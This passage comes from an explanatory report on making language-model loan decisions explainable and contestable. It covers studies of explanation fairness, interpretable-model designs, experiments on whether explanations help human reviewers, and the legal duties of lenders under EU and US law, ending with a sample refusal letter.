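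A lender's model might explain decisions more fully to some applicants than to others, even if the decisions themselves were fair. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet and Qwen3 32B. The study used 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The prompts in each pair differed only in a detail, usually a name, that suggested the person's gender, race, age or religion. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model to explain it, so the study measured how models justify a decision they are given, not whether they report their own reasons faithfully.

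Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading difficulty, and reports statistically significant disparities on all of them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because he took the size of the difference for each pair, regardless of direction, and tested whether the typical difference was greater than zero. Two different texts will usually differ in length, so the test would probably give a significant result even if the models treated every group alike. A fair comparison would also include pairs of names from the same group, to show how much explanations vary when the group stays the same, but Veldanda describes no such control.

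The direction of the differences is more informative. Veldanda reports 25 such comparisons, covering five measures and five kinds of group, and only four are statistically significant. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but this comes from only eight pairs of prompts. No differences by race or age were significant. With 25 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, so these findings are worth following up but are not yet established.

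The differences between models are larger. Paired explanations differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. An applicant who got the short explanation would have reason to complain, whatever caused the difference. Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading difficulty.

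The lender could run a better version of this test on its own system. It would take a sample of refused applications, change only the name, and generate several explanations for each version. It would then compare the differences between groups with the differences between two names from the same group. If explanations for one group were consistently shorter or vaguer, by more than the variation within a group, the lender would have evidence of unequal treatment. It would still have to check that the reasons were true, because two applicants could receive equally long and courteous letters that both wrongly gave income as the reason for refusal.

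## Building systems whose decisions can be explained

Attribution, internal analysis and self-explanation are all attempts to explain an opaque decision after the system has made it. The alternative is to design the system so that people can follow how it reaches a decision. A lender could do this by giving the language model less to decide, or by using a model built to be readable.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

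Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her central point is that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be right in every case. If it always matched the model, it would be a readable substitute, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misleads one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether they are among those misled.

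Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that this is not generally true when the data come in columns with clear meanings, such as income or the number of missed payments. Accuracy matters to applicants too, because a less accurate lender turns away more people who would have repaid. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models of credit risk, and Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin report that this model was as accurate as the team's best black box.

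A loan application written in ordinary sentences has no columns, so this evidence does not show that a scorecard could replace the lender's language model. But the lender could use the language model only to fill in the columns, and use a scorecard to make the decision.

### Separating reading from deciding

In this design, the language model answers a fixed list of factual questions about the application, quoting a passage for each answer, and makes no recommendation. Suppose the lender uses the simple scorecard described earlier, with a starting score of 600 and a pass mark of 500.

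| Question | Model's answer | Passage quoted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the applicant missed payments? | Yes | "I missed two payments on an earlier loan" | −120 |
| Is the applicant new to the job? | Yes | "I started my current job in March" | −20 |

The applicant scores 460, so the lender refuses the loan. The explanation is the sum itself. The lender can work out the effect of changing either answer without running the language model again. For example, a longer time in the job would have raised the score only to 480.

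How the model got from the text to "yes" remains opaque, but this is a much narrower question than why a model returned 0.80, and a person can check the answer against the application. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, recommends storing each answer with a record of its source and having a program check that the quoted text appears there. The rules then accept or reject each proposed fact and record the reason. If someone later withdraws a document, the system also withdraws whatever depended on it.

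These checks do not catch every mistake. Suppose another applicant, also new to a job, has never missed a payment but writes, "When my brother missed two payments, I covered them." The model records the missed payments as the applicant's own. The scorecard calculates 460 instead of 580, and the refusal letter gives missed payments as the main reason. The sum is correct and the quoted words are in the application. The explanation is faithful, because the recorded missed payments did cause the refusal, but the record is wrong. The applicant can still spot the error and challenge it, especially if the letter includes the quotation.

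Small error rates also add up. If the model answers each question correctly 98 per cent of the time and the scorecard uses ten answers, nearly one application in five will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. Many of these errors would not change the decision, but to find out how many do, the lender would need to compare a sample of extracted facts with the original documents.

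The system also needs a way to handle unclear evidence. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that can mark a billing item as supported, not supported or impossible to evaluate. Fixed rules check matters such as maximum counts and conflicting items, and a language model handles questions that require understanding text. The billing system keeps the model's original verdict alongside the final result, so an auditor can see whether the result came from the model or from a later check of its evidence. A lender could similarly send ambiguous applications to a credit officer.

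In another version, described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the language model writes the rules by turning legislation into code, and a separate logic program applies them to each applicant's data. Every rule links to the clause it came from. People can review the rules before anyone uses them, which is easier than reviewing every application, but a mistake they miss affects everyone the rule covers.

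The refusal letter needs care too. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that existing systems of this general kind check decisions or rules, but not whether the letters explaining the decisions are legally adequate. A language model asked to write the letter freely might add low income as a reason even though the scorecard never used it. A template filled in from the scorecard's record avoids this.

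The scorecard's main disadvantage is that it ignores anything without a column. An applicant might explain that they missed the payments while in hospital, which a credit officer would probably consider. The lender can add a column for this, but it cannot anticipate every circumstance. *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends the design only where people already know how to make the decision and can write it down as rules.

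### Answers that cite their sources

Many systems that answer questions from documents attach citations to their answers. In some, a search program splits the documents into passages and finds those closest in meaning to the question. It numbers these passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that includes some of the numbers as citations. Other systems write the answer first and then look for passages that match it. An answer might read "The applicant missed payments in March and April", with a link to a page of a bank statement. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a proposal to treat this kind of grounding in retrieved data as one way to explain an individual output.

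A model generates citation numbers in the same way as any other token, so nothing guarantees that the cited passage supports the sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found that even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30 per cent of its statements on medical questions. Newer models may do better, but a lender would have to test this on its own documents.

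A citation that supports a statement does not show that the source caused it. The answer may have come from the model's training, or been a guess, with a fitting passage cited afterwards. Jonas Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and estimate that it affected up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiments. The lender could test for it by removing the cited passage and checking whether the answer changes.

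The difference matters a great deal for a decision. A model could recommend refusal because of the applicant's postcode, yet correctly cite a bank statement showing missed payments and the policy that allows the lender to refuse because of them. The problem is much smaller in the scorecard design, where the model supplies only facts and a supported fact earns the same points whatever led the model to it.

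### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has something like a scorecard inside the neural network. The input passes through ordinary layers to a layer with one number for each named concept, and a weighted sum of these numbers gives the answer:

score = Σ wⱼaⱼ + b

Here aⱼ is the activation of concept j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. If "missed payments" had an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it would add 1.8 to the score for refusal. The last step is therefore as easy to explain as a scorecard, but the layers that calculate the activations remain opaque.

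Researchers first developed the design for images. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to large collections of text. ChatGPT generated between 208 and 476 concepts for each collection, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews, and a smaller model scored how close each training text was in meaning to each concept. The researchers trained the concept layer to match these scores and then fitted the weighted sum. They compared the results with those of RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model trained for the same tasks in the usual way.

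| Task | Ordinary model | Concept model | Concept model with corrected labels | Concepts labelled by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

With corrected labels, the concept model almost matched the ordinary one. This seems to support Rudin's view, but the correction used the right answers. Each concept belonged to one answer, and the researchers set its score to zero in every training text with a different answer. In the loan example, "missed payments" would belong to "refuse", so its score would be zero for everyone who got a loan, including people who had missed payments. The concept would then partly mean "an application that the lender refused",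 so it would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

The last column gives results for a version based on earlier designs, which is the closest to the lender's extraction system. It scored 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues labelled only 1,000 texts per collection because labelling was so slow, and more labels might have narrowed the gap. Sorting reviews and news is also much easier than judging credit risk, so we can't tell from these figures how much performance a lender's system would lose.

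Sun and colleagues also tested whether a named concept affected the answers. When they switched off "overpriced", the model's classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79 per cent of these reviews as complaining about the price. The concept therefore influenced the output, but it seems to have responded to something other than price in the remaining 21 per cent. In another test, people preferred the new model's explanations to those of the version with concepts labelled by Llama. The researchers call this a test of faithfulness, but the people saw only the text and the explanations, so they could judge only how plausible the explanations were.

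### When a concept contains more than its name

Researchers call the underlying problem concept leakage. Suppose the activation for "missed payments" should be 0 or 1, but the model can use any number in between. It might give 0.93 to younger applicants and 0.97 to older ones, and that difference could affect the final sum. A letter that gave "missed payments" as the reason would then omit the effect of age. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as a concept's activation containing more information about the answer than the true concept does.

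One sign of leakage is accuracy higher than the true concepts alone would allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this surplus, and warns that correcting a concept by hand can make a leaking model less accurate, because the correction removes the hidden information. Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a new image model showed no sign of leakage in such tests. It also reports that when several models were given the true value of every concept, which should help, the accuracy of one older design fell sharply.

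Leakage is harder to prevent when a model writes text, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave a version of Llama 3 8B some unnamed neurons alongside the named concepts. They trained the unnamed neurons to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible, so that the model would not rely on those neurons for them. They then activated one concept at a time, such as "sport", and checked whether the model wrote about it. On news topics it did so 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the extra training. On three of the four text collections, the model's writing became less fluent by a standard measure, which is how predictable the text is to another model, though they consider the difference small.

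### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released an eight-billion-parameter model on 23 February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs calls it the first inherently interpretable language model, although Sun and colleagues had adapted a model of the same size more than a year earlier. The main difference is that Guide Labs trained its model with concepts from the start, on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model has 33,732 named concepts and another 101,196 without predefined names that it developed in training.

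According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, the score for each possible token is the sum of three parts:

token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts don't capture. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Suppose the score for "refuse" was 2.0, with 0.9 from named concepts, 0.8 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual. By the company's measure, concepts would account for 85 per cent of the score, but named concepts would account for only 45 per cent.

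*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. But small test models that Guide Labs trained without the residual scored about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, instead of 36, so the company kept the residual. Removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence than the percentage that the concepts matter.

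The names seem reasonably accurate but far from perfect. A language model rated them 3.77 out of 5 on average after comparing them with the words that each concept made more likely. The technical report also acknowledges that the layers before the concepts remain opaque, so the design does not make the whole model understandable. The model can retrieve training passages similar to its output, but similarity does not show that those passages influenced the output. Guide Labs left this function out of the public release.

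Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, scored 48.2, Llama 3 8B scored 60.0 and OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3. All three were trained with at least twice as much computation, so these scores do not show how much interpretability itself affects performance. To measure that effect, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without concepts. Those with concepts performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with model size. However, the largest of these models used only about 1/250 of the computation of Steerling-8B, which did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The result is encouraging, but it is not a direct comparison at full size.

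### Models with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the layers themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

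For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy at predicting code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the text.

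To check each circuit, Gao and colleagues froze every other part of the model at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they froze only the circuit, performance collapsed. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The full model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the explanation predicted behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

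*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights could be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. A researcher also needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely.

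They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two. In an early test, changing the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text also changed which mark the ordinary model used to close it. A developer might one day use this method to study one narrow behaviour of a large model, such as how it treats missed payments. But Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

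## Whether explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can be accurate and still useless to its reader. Suppose a credit officer sees a model's recommendation to refuse a loan, along with an accurate explanation that missed payments raised the applicant's risk score. The officer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and the explanation may or may not make that easier. The EU AI Act requires some explanations to be "clear and meaningful", but we need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation improves what they do.

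### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring trust alone covers only acceptance. In a hypothetical trial, a credit officer reviews 100 recommendations without explanations and a similar 100 with them. In each batch, 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
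| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All recommendations accepted | 68 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 |

With explanations, the officer accepts 16 more recommendations and would probably report more trust in the model. But eight of those recommendations are right and eight are wrong, so the number of correct decisions stays at 72. If the wrong recommendations are all refusals, twice as many people are wrongly refused a loan.

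### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

In most experiments with language models, the "explanation" is a text that supports the answer but may not describe how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such texts on 308 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some suggestions came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

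| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time.

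Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's population, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. This suggests that an explanation can help readers notice an error if it includes something they can check, although differences between the questions might account for part of the gap.

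*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to lending. The 320 Prolific participants read a table of facts about a person and judged whether the person earned more than a set amount or, in another version, would pass a school course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, though participants followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, even though participants found out after every decision whether they had been right.

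Readers may accept fewer wrong answers if they see the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised this to 58.0 per cent, while arguments on both sides lowered it to 46.9 per cent.

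The two-sided version also helped people recognise right answers, but the evidence for this version is weak. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so even the 11-point gap between the two kinds of explanation could be due to chance. The one-sided explanation also had benefits. It increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, and overall accuracy rose from 53.8 to 58.3 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for the two-sided version.

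### When explanations help

Explanations made a large difference in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5 per cent right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent right, which was better than the model alone. They corrected 47.5 per cent of the model's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy to 55.5 per cent.

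The other two experiments used visual puzzles, and explanations did not improve accuracy in either. In one, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent unaided to 49.8 per cent with the answer, and was 48.8 per cent with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

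*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. This fits the LSAT, where each question contains everything needed to settle it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A credit officer can verify from the application that someone missed two payments, but not that missing them makes the person unlikely to repay. We therefore expect explanations to help the officer catch misread facts more than poor estimates of risk.

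Explanations have also helped professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Those who received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received GPT-4's standard output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

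Some of this gain may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy, but it was not significant in the cases where the model did equally well in every format. They point out that this comparison excludes cases in which the model's help made more of a difference.

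The reasoning also did little to help radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the model about 30 per cent of the time with either format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to improve their results. If the model were usually wrong, following it more often would make their results worse. A third format, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, made errors harder to catch. Radiologists who saw it accepted a wrong first suggestion at least 63 per cent of the time, perhaps because the list looked complete.

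### Liking an explanation and understanding it

A firm that tests its explanations by asking readers whether they like them may choose the wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. When responses included no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating to 5.5 for both right answers (from 2.6) and wrong ones (from 2.8).

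People can also feel that they understand a system when they do not. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Responses were positive 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written them after the answer was given. The figure was 56.5 per cent for the reasoning text that the original model had produced before answering.

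*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares the formats people prefer with how well they find errors in them. The study showed 50 people, recruited in university classes, reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, with errors inserted in some of the texts. The most popular format, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, got 13 votes, and plain step-by-step reasoning got 11. But participants located the inserted error 95.5 per cent of the time in the step-by-step version and 57.1 per cent in the plan-first version, which also led to more false alarms. A two-vote margin is too small to establish which format people prefer, but the difference in finding errors is hard to dismiss.

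Lower trust does not necessarily change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about academic research to its evidence. The interface made users trust the answers less, but they relied on the answers as much as before. The researchers suspect that checking took too much effort.

Making evidence easier to reach may help. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 Prolific participants had to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. Only three opened none, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored links to outside websites. A lender could similarly put the relevant page of a bank statement next to the model's recommendation.

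The Court of Justice suggested that counterfactual explanations might satisfy the GDPR. But in a loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants given counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than those shown the influence of each factor. These participants were assessing other people's applications, and a refused applicant might find a counterfactual more useful. The result also relies on people's own reports of how well they understood. Asking them to predict the system's next decision is a stricter test, and Hong and Roth found in the experiment mentioned earlier that a model's explanations can help people do this.

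### How much people want explanations

Users of chatbots rarely complain that they cannot get an explanation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to classify the risks that Reddit users reported with seven chatbots, in discussions up to June 2025. Explainability and interpretability made up 1.23 per cent of the reports. Problems with accuracy and reliability averaged 61.3 per cent across the chatbots. Accountability and transparency was a separate category, averaging 16.1 per cent, so some complaints about opacity may have been counted there instead.

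Explanations often mattered to users only when the stakes were high and they had to verify an answer. At other times, some found a full explanation a nuisance. One user thought the average user probably "wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic", and another preferred the chatbot to remain mysterious.

People question answers more often than these complaints suggest. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7 per cent of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Many of these replies may have been simple corrections, so the figure could overstate demand for explanations. The chatbots gave users little to check. In these exchanges, 31.9 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority,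 but only 1.33 per cent included a written-out web address.

Neither study covers people who have been refused something by an AI system. A chatbot user can ignore a doubtful answer, but a loan applicant cannot ignore the lender's decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, observes that people may demand less explanation when a decision goes in their favour, though they may still want to check that it was lawful and fair. The low figure for chatbots is therefore a poor guide to what refused applicants want.

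### Contesting a refusal

A loan applicant may fully understand a refusal and still be unable to challenge it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes advice on getting a better result next time from evidence for contesting the decision already made. The advice assumes the lender was right that the applicant would not have repaid, which is the judgment an applicant contesting the refusal disputes.

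In the loan example, the counterfactual about missed payments is enough to contest the refusal if the applicant never missed any, because it identifies the false information that decided the case. If the payments were late because the applicant was in hospital, the applicant has to show that those late payments are a poor guide to future repayment, which the counterfactual does not help with. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to test the system with modified inputs, so that applicants can gather their own evidence without seeing the model's internals. Contesting is harder when a credit officer is involved, because the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the model's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out.

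Researchers have tested some outcomes much more than others, and mostly with people who had little at stake.

| Outcome | Who took part in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Paid online participants, people in university classes |
| Self-reported understanding | Paid online participants, people assessing others' loan applications |
| Predicting the system | Volunteers or paid participants, not refused applicants |
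| Quality of decisions | Paid online participants, radiologists |
| Contesting a refusal | Nobody |

Role-play is the closest that studies come to testing explanations on affected people. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), members of the public rated explanations in written scenarios, including one about a 67-year-old retiree refused a loan for home renovations. Their ratings show what people find satisfying when they imagine a refusal, but none of the participants was trying to reverse a real one.

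A direct test would follow real applicants, including some the lender refused because of an error in its records. Researchers could count how many of them found the error and got the decision reversed, and how many other applicants made appeals that could not succeed. Asking applicants to rate the letters explaining the lender's decisions would not measure this, because a convincing letter citing low income might satisfy someone who had good grounds to appeal.

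## How existing methods can meet the legal duties

An applicant who is refused a loan needs reasons that are true and specific enough to contest. A lender can already supply most of these reasons by running its model on edited copies of the application, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. The duties to document a system are harder to meet, because much of the evidence belongs to the company that built the language model.

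The table below lists the main duties and the evidence that could satisfy them. It covers the case where the lender built its loan-assessment system on a rented model, which probably makes the lender both provider and deployer under the EU AI Act.

| Duty | Who owes it | Suitable method | Access needed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision to the applicant (GDPR) | Lender | Repeated tests on edited copies of the application | The model's answers | Factors that nobody tested may also have mattered |
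| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Lender, as deployer | Record of how staff used the score, plus the same tests | The model's answers, staff notes | Unclear whether the lender must explain the score itself |
| Give specific reasons for refusing credit (US Regulation B) | Lender | Removing each factor in turn and ranking the effects | The model's answers | No agreed way to rank factors that reinforce each other |
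| Explain the main criteria where technically feasible (South Korea) | Lender | Effect of each factor across many applications | The model's answers | No settled meaning of "feasible" |
| Keep logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Lender, as provider | Automatic record of inputs, versions and outputs | The lender's own system | Nobody can rerun a version that the vendor has retired |
| Help staff interpret and overrule outputs (Articles 13 and 14) | Lender, as provider | Error rates for each range of scores, known faults, source text beside each recommendation | The model's answers, repayment records | Little evidence that explanations help credit officers catch errors |
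| Write technical documentation (Article 11) | Lender, as provider | Design records and test results | The model's answers, the developer's documents | The developer may not disclose enough |
| Document a general-purpose model (Article 53) | The model's developer | Records of design, training and testing | Everything | Does not explain any single output |

The lender can already use every method in its own rows. Research is still needed to prove that no untested factor affected a decision, to describe the internal steps that led to a score of 0.80, and to trace that score to a large model's pretraining data. None of the laws covered here requires the last two in an applicant's letter. Ruling out untested factors is more of a problem, because both EU and US law call for the actual reasons, and a lender could honestly report the missed payments without knowing that the applicant's postcode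 had also raised the score.

### Recording and testing the decision

The lender has to collect its evidence when it makes the decision, because the vendor may later retire the model version or change the software that runs it. For each application, the log should contain the full text sent to the model, including the lender's instructions and any documents the system retrieved. It should also contain the model version and settings, the score, the threshold and any reasoning the model wrote. If anyone reviewed the case, the log should record who they were, what they saw and whether they changed the outcome. In the example, nobody reviewed the case because the refusal was automatic.

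A second record should describe the model itself. *Guideline E-23* sets out how OSFI, Canada's banking and insurance regulator, expects firms to manage their models. It ends with a list of details that would suit the lender's record, including the model's version, developer, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and last review date, and the names of the people who reviewed and approved it. With both records, an investigator could find out whether the version that produced the 0.80 had a known fault.

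The example has assumed so far that the same text always gets the same score. A real model's scores can vary, so the lender should test each version of the application several times. It should also vary the wording of each edit, because the wording can affect the score. Suppose the lender tries five wordings of each version and runs each wording four times.

| Version of the application | Average score | Range | Refusals |
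|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.80 | 0.76–0.84 | 20 of 20 |
| Longer time in the job | 0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 20 of 20 |
| No missed payments | 0.35 | 0.29–0.42 | 0 of 20 |
| Neither problem | 0.30 | 0.25–0.35 | 0 of 20 |
| Income doubled | 0.80 | 0.75–0.84 | 20 of 20 |

No range crosses 0.50, so the missed payments decided the case whichever wording the lender used. Twenty runs are not many, though. If the version without missed payments had a 14 per cent chance of refusal, all 20 runs would still end in grants about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a refusal rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 runs, assuming the runs are independent. Here the scores are far enough below 0.50 that 20 runs seems reasonable.

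Repeated runs matter most for applications near the threshold. If an application scored 0.52 on one run and 0.48 on the next, the outcome would depend on chance, and a letter that gave only the missed payments as the reason would not be faithful. The lender should send such cases to a credit officer.

The income test checks a reason the model might have output if prompted for one. The lender should also test details that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's name, postcode and writing style. It can't test everything, so it should list in the log what it tested.

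### The refusal letter

With these results, the lender could write the following letter.

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. An automated system made this decision using only the information in your application, and no member of staff reviewed it. The main reason is that you missed payments on an earlier debt. You wrote, "I missed two payments on an earlier loan." The short time you have been in your current job also counted against you, but less. Our system scores each application between 0 and 1, and we refuse any that scores above 0.50. Yours scored 0.80. To find out why, we tested changed copies of your application. Without the missed payments, the score was about 0.35, and we would have granted the loan. With the missed payments but a longer time in your job, it was about 0.60, and we would still have refused. A higher income made no difference in our test. These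 results apply to your application as it stands today. Other changes in your circumstances, or changes to our system, could affect a new application, so we cannot promise you a loan in future. If you did not miss these payments, or if there were circumstances we should know about, you can tell us and send any evidence you have. You can also ask for a member of staff to review the decision.

The second paragraph states the reasons that US credit law requires, although a real American notice would also need some standard wording, including the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. The third is the kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough under the GDPR. The last paragraph gives the applicant a way to use the explanation, which matters most if the record of missed payments is wrong.

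The lender could calculate from the Shapley values that missed payments were "75 per cent" of the reason, but the letter leaves out this figure, which an applicant could not check or use. The lender can repeat the test in court with the missed payments removed, if that version of the model still exists.

### How far the advice in a letter holds

The letter's warning about other changes is vague. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to make such warnings precise. In its example, a lender tells a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in the bank. She gets a raise of $5,000 and saves the extra money for two years. She now has the $14,000, but she is also 34 and earns more, so a complicated model might still refuse her even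 though the lender's statement was true.

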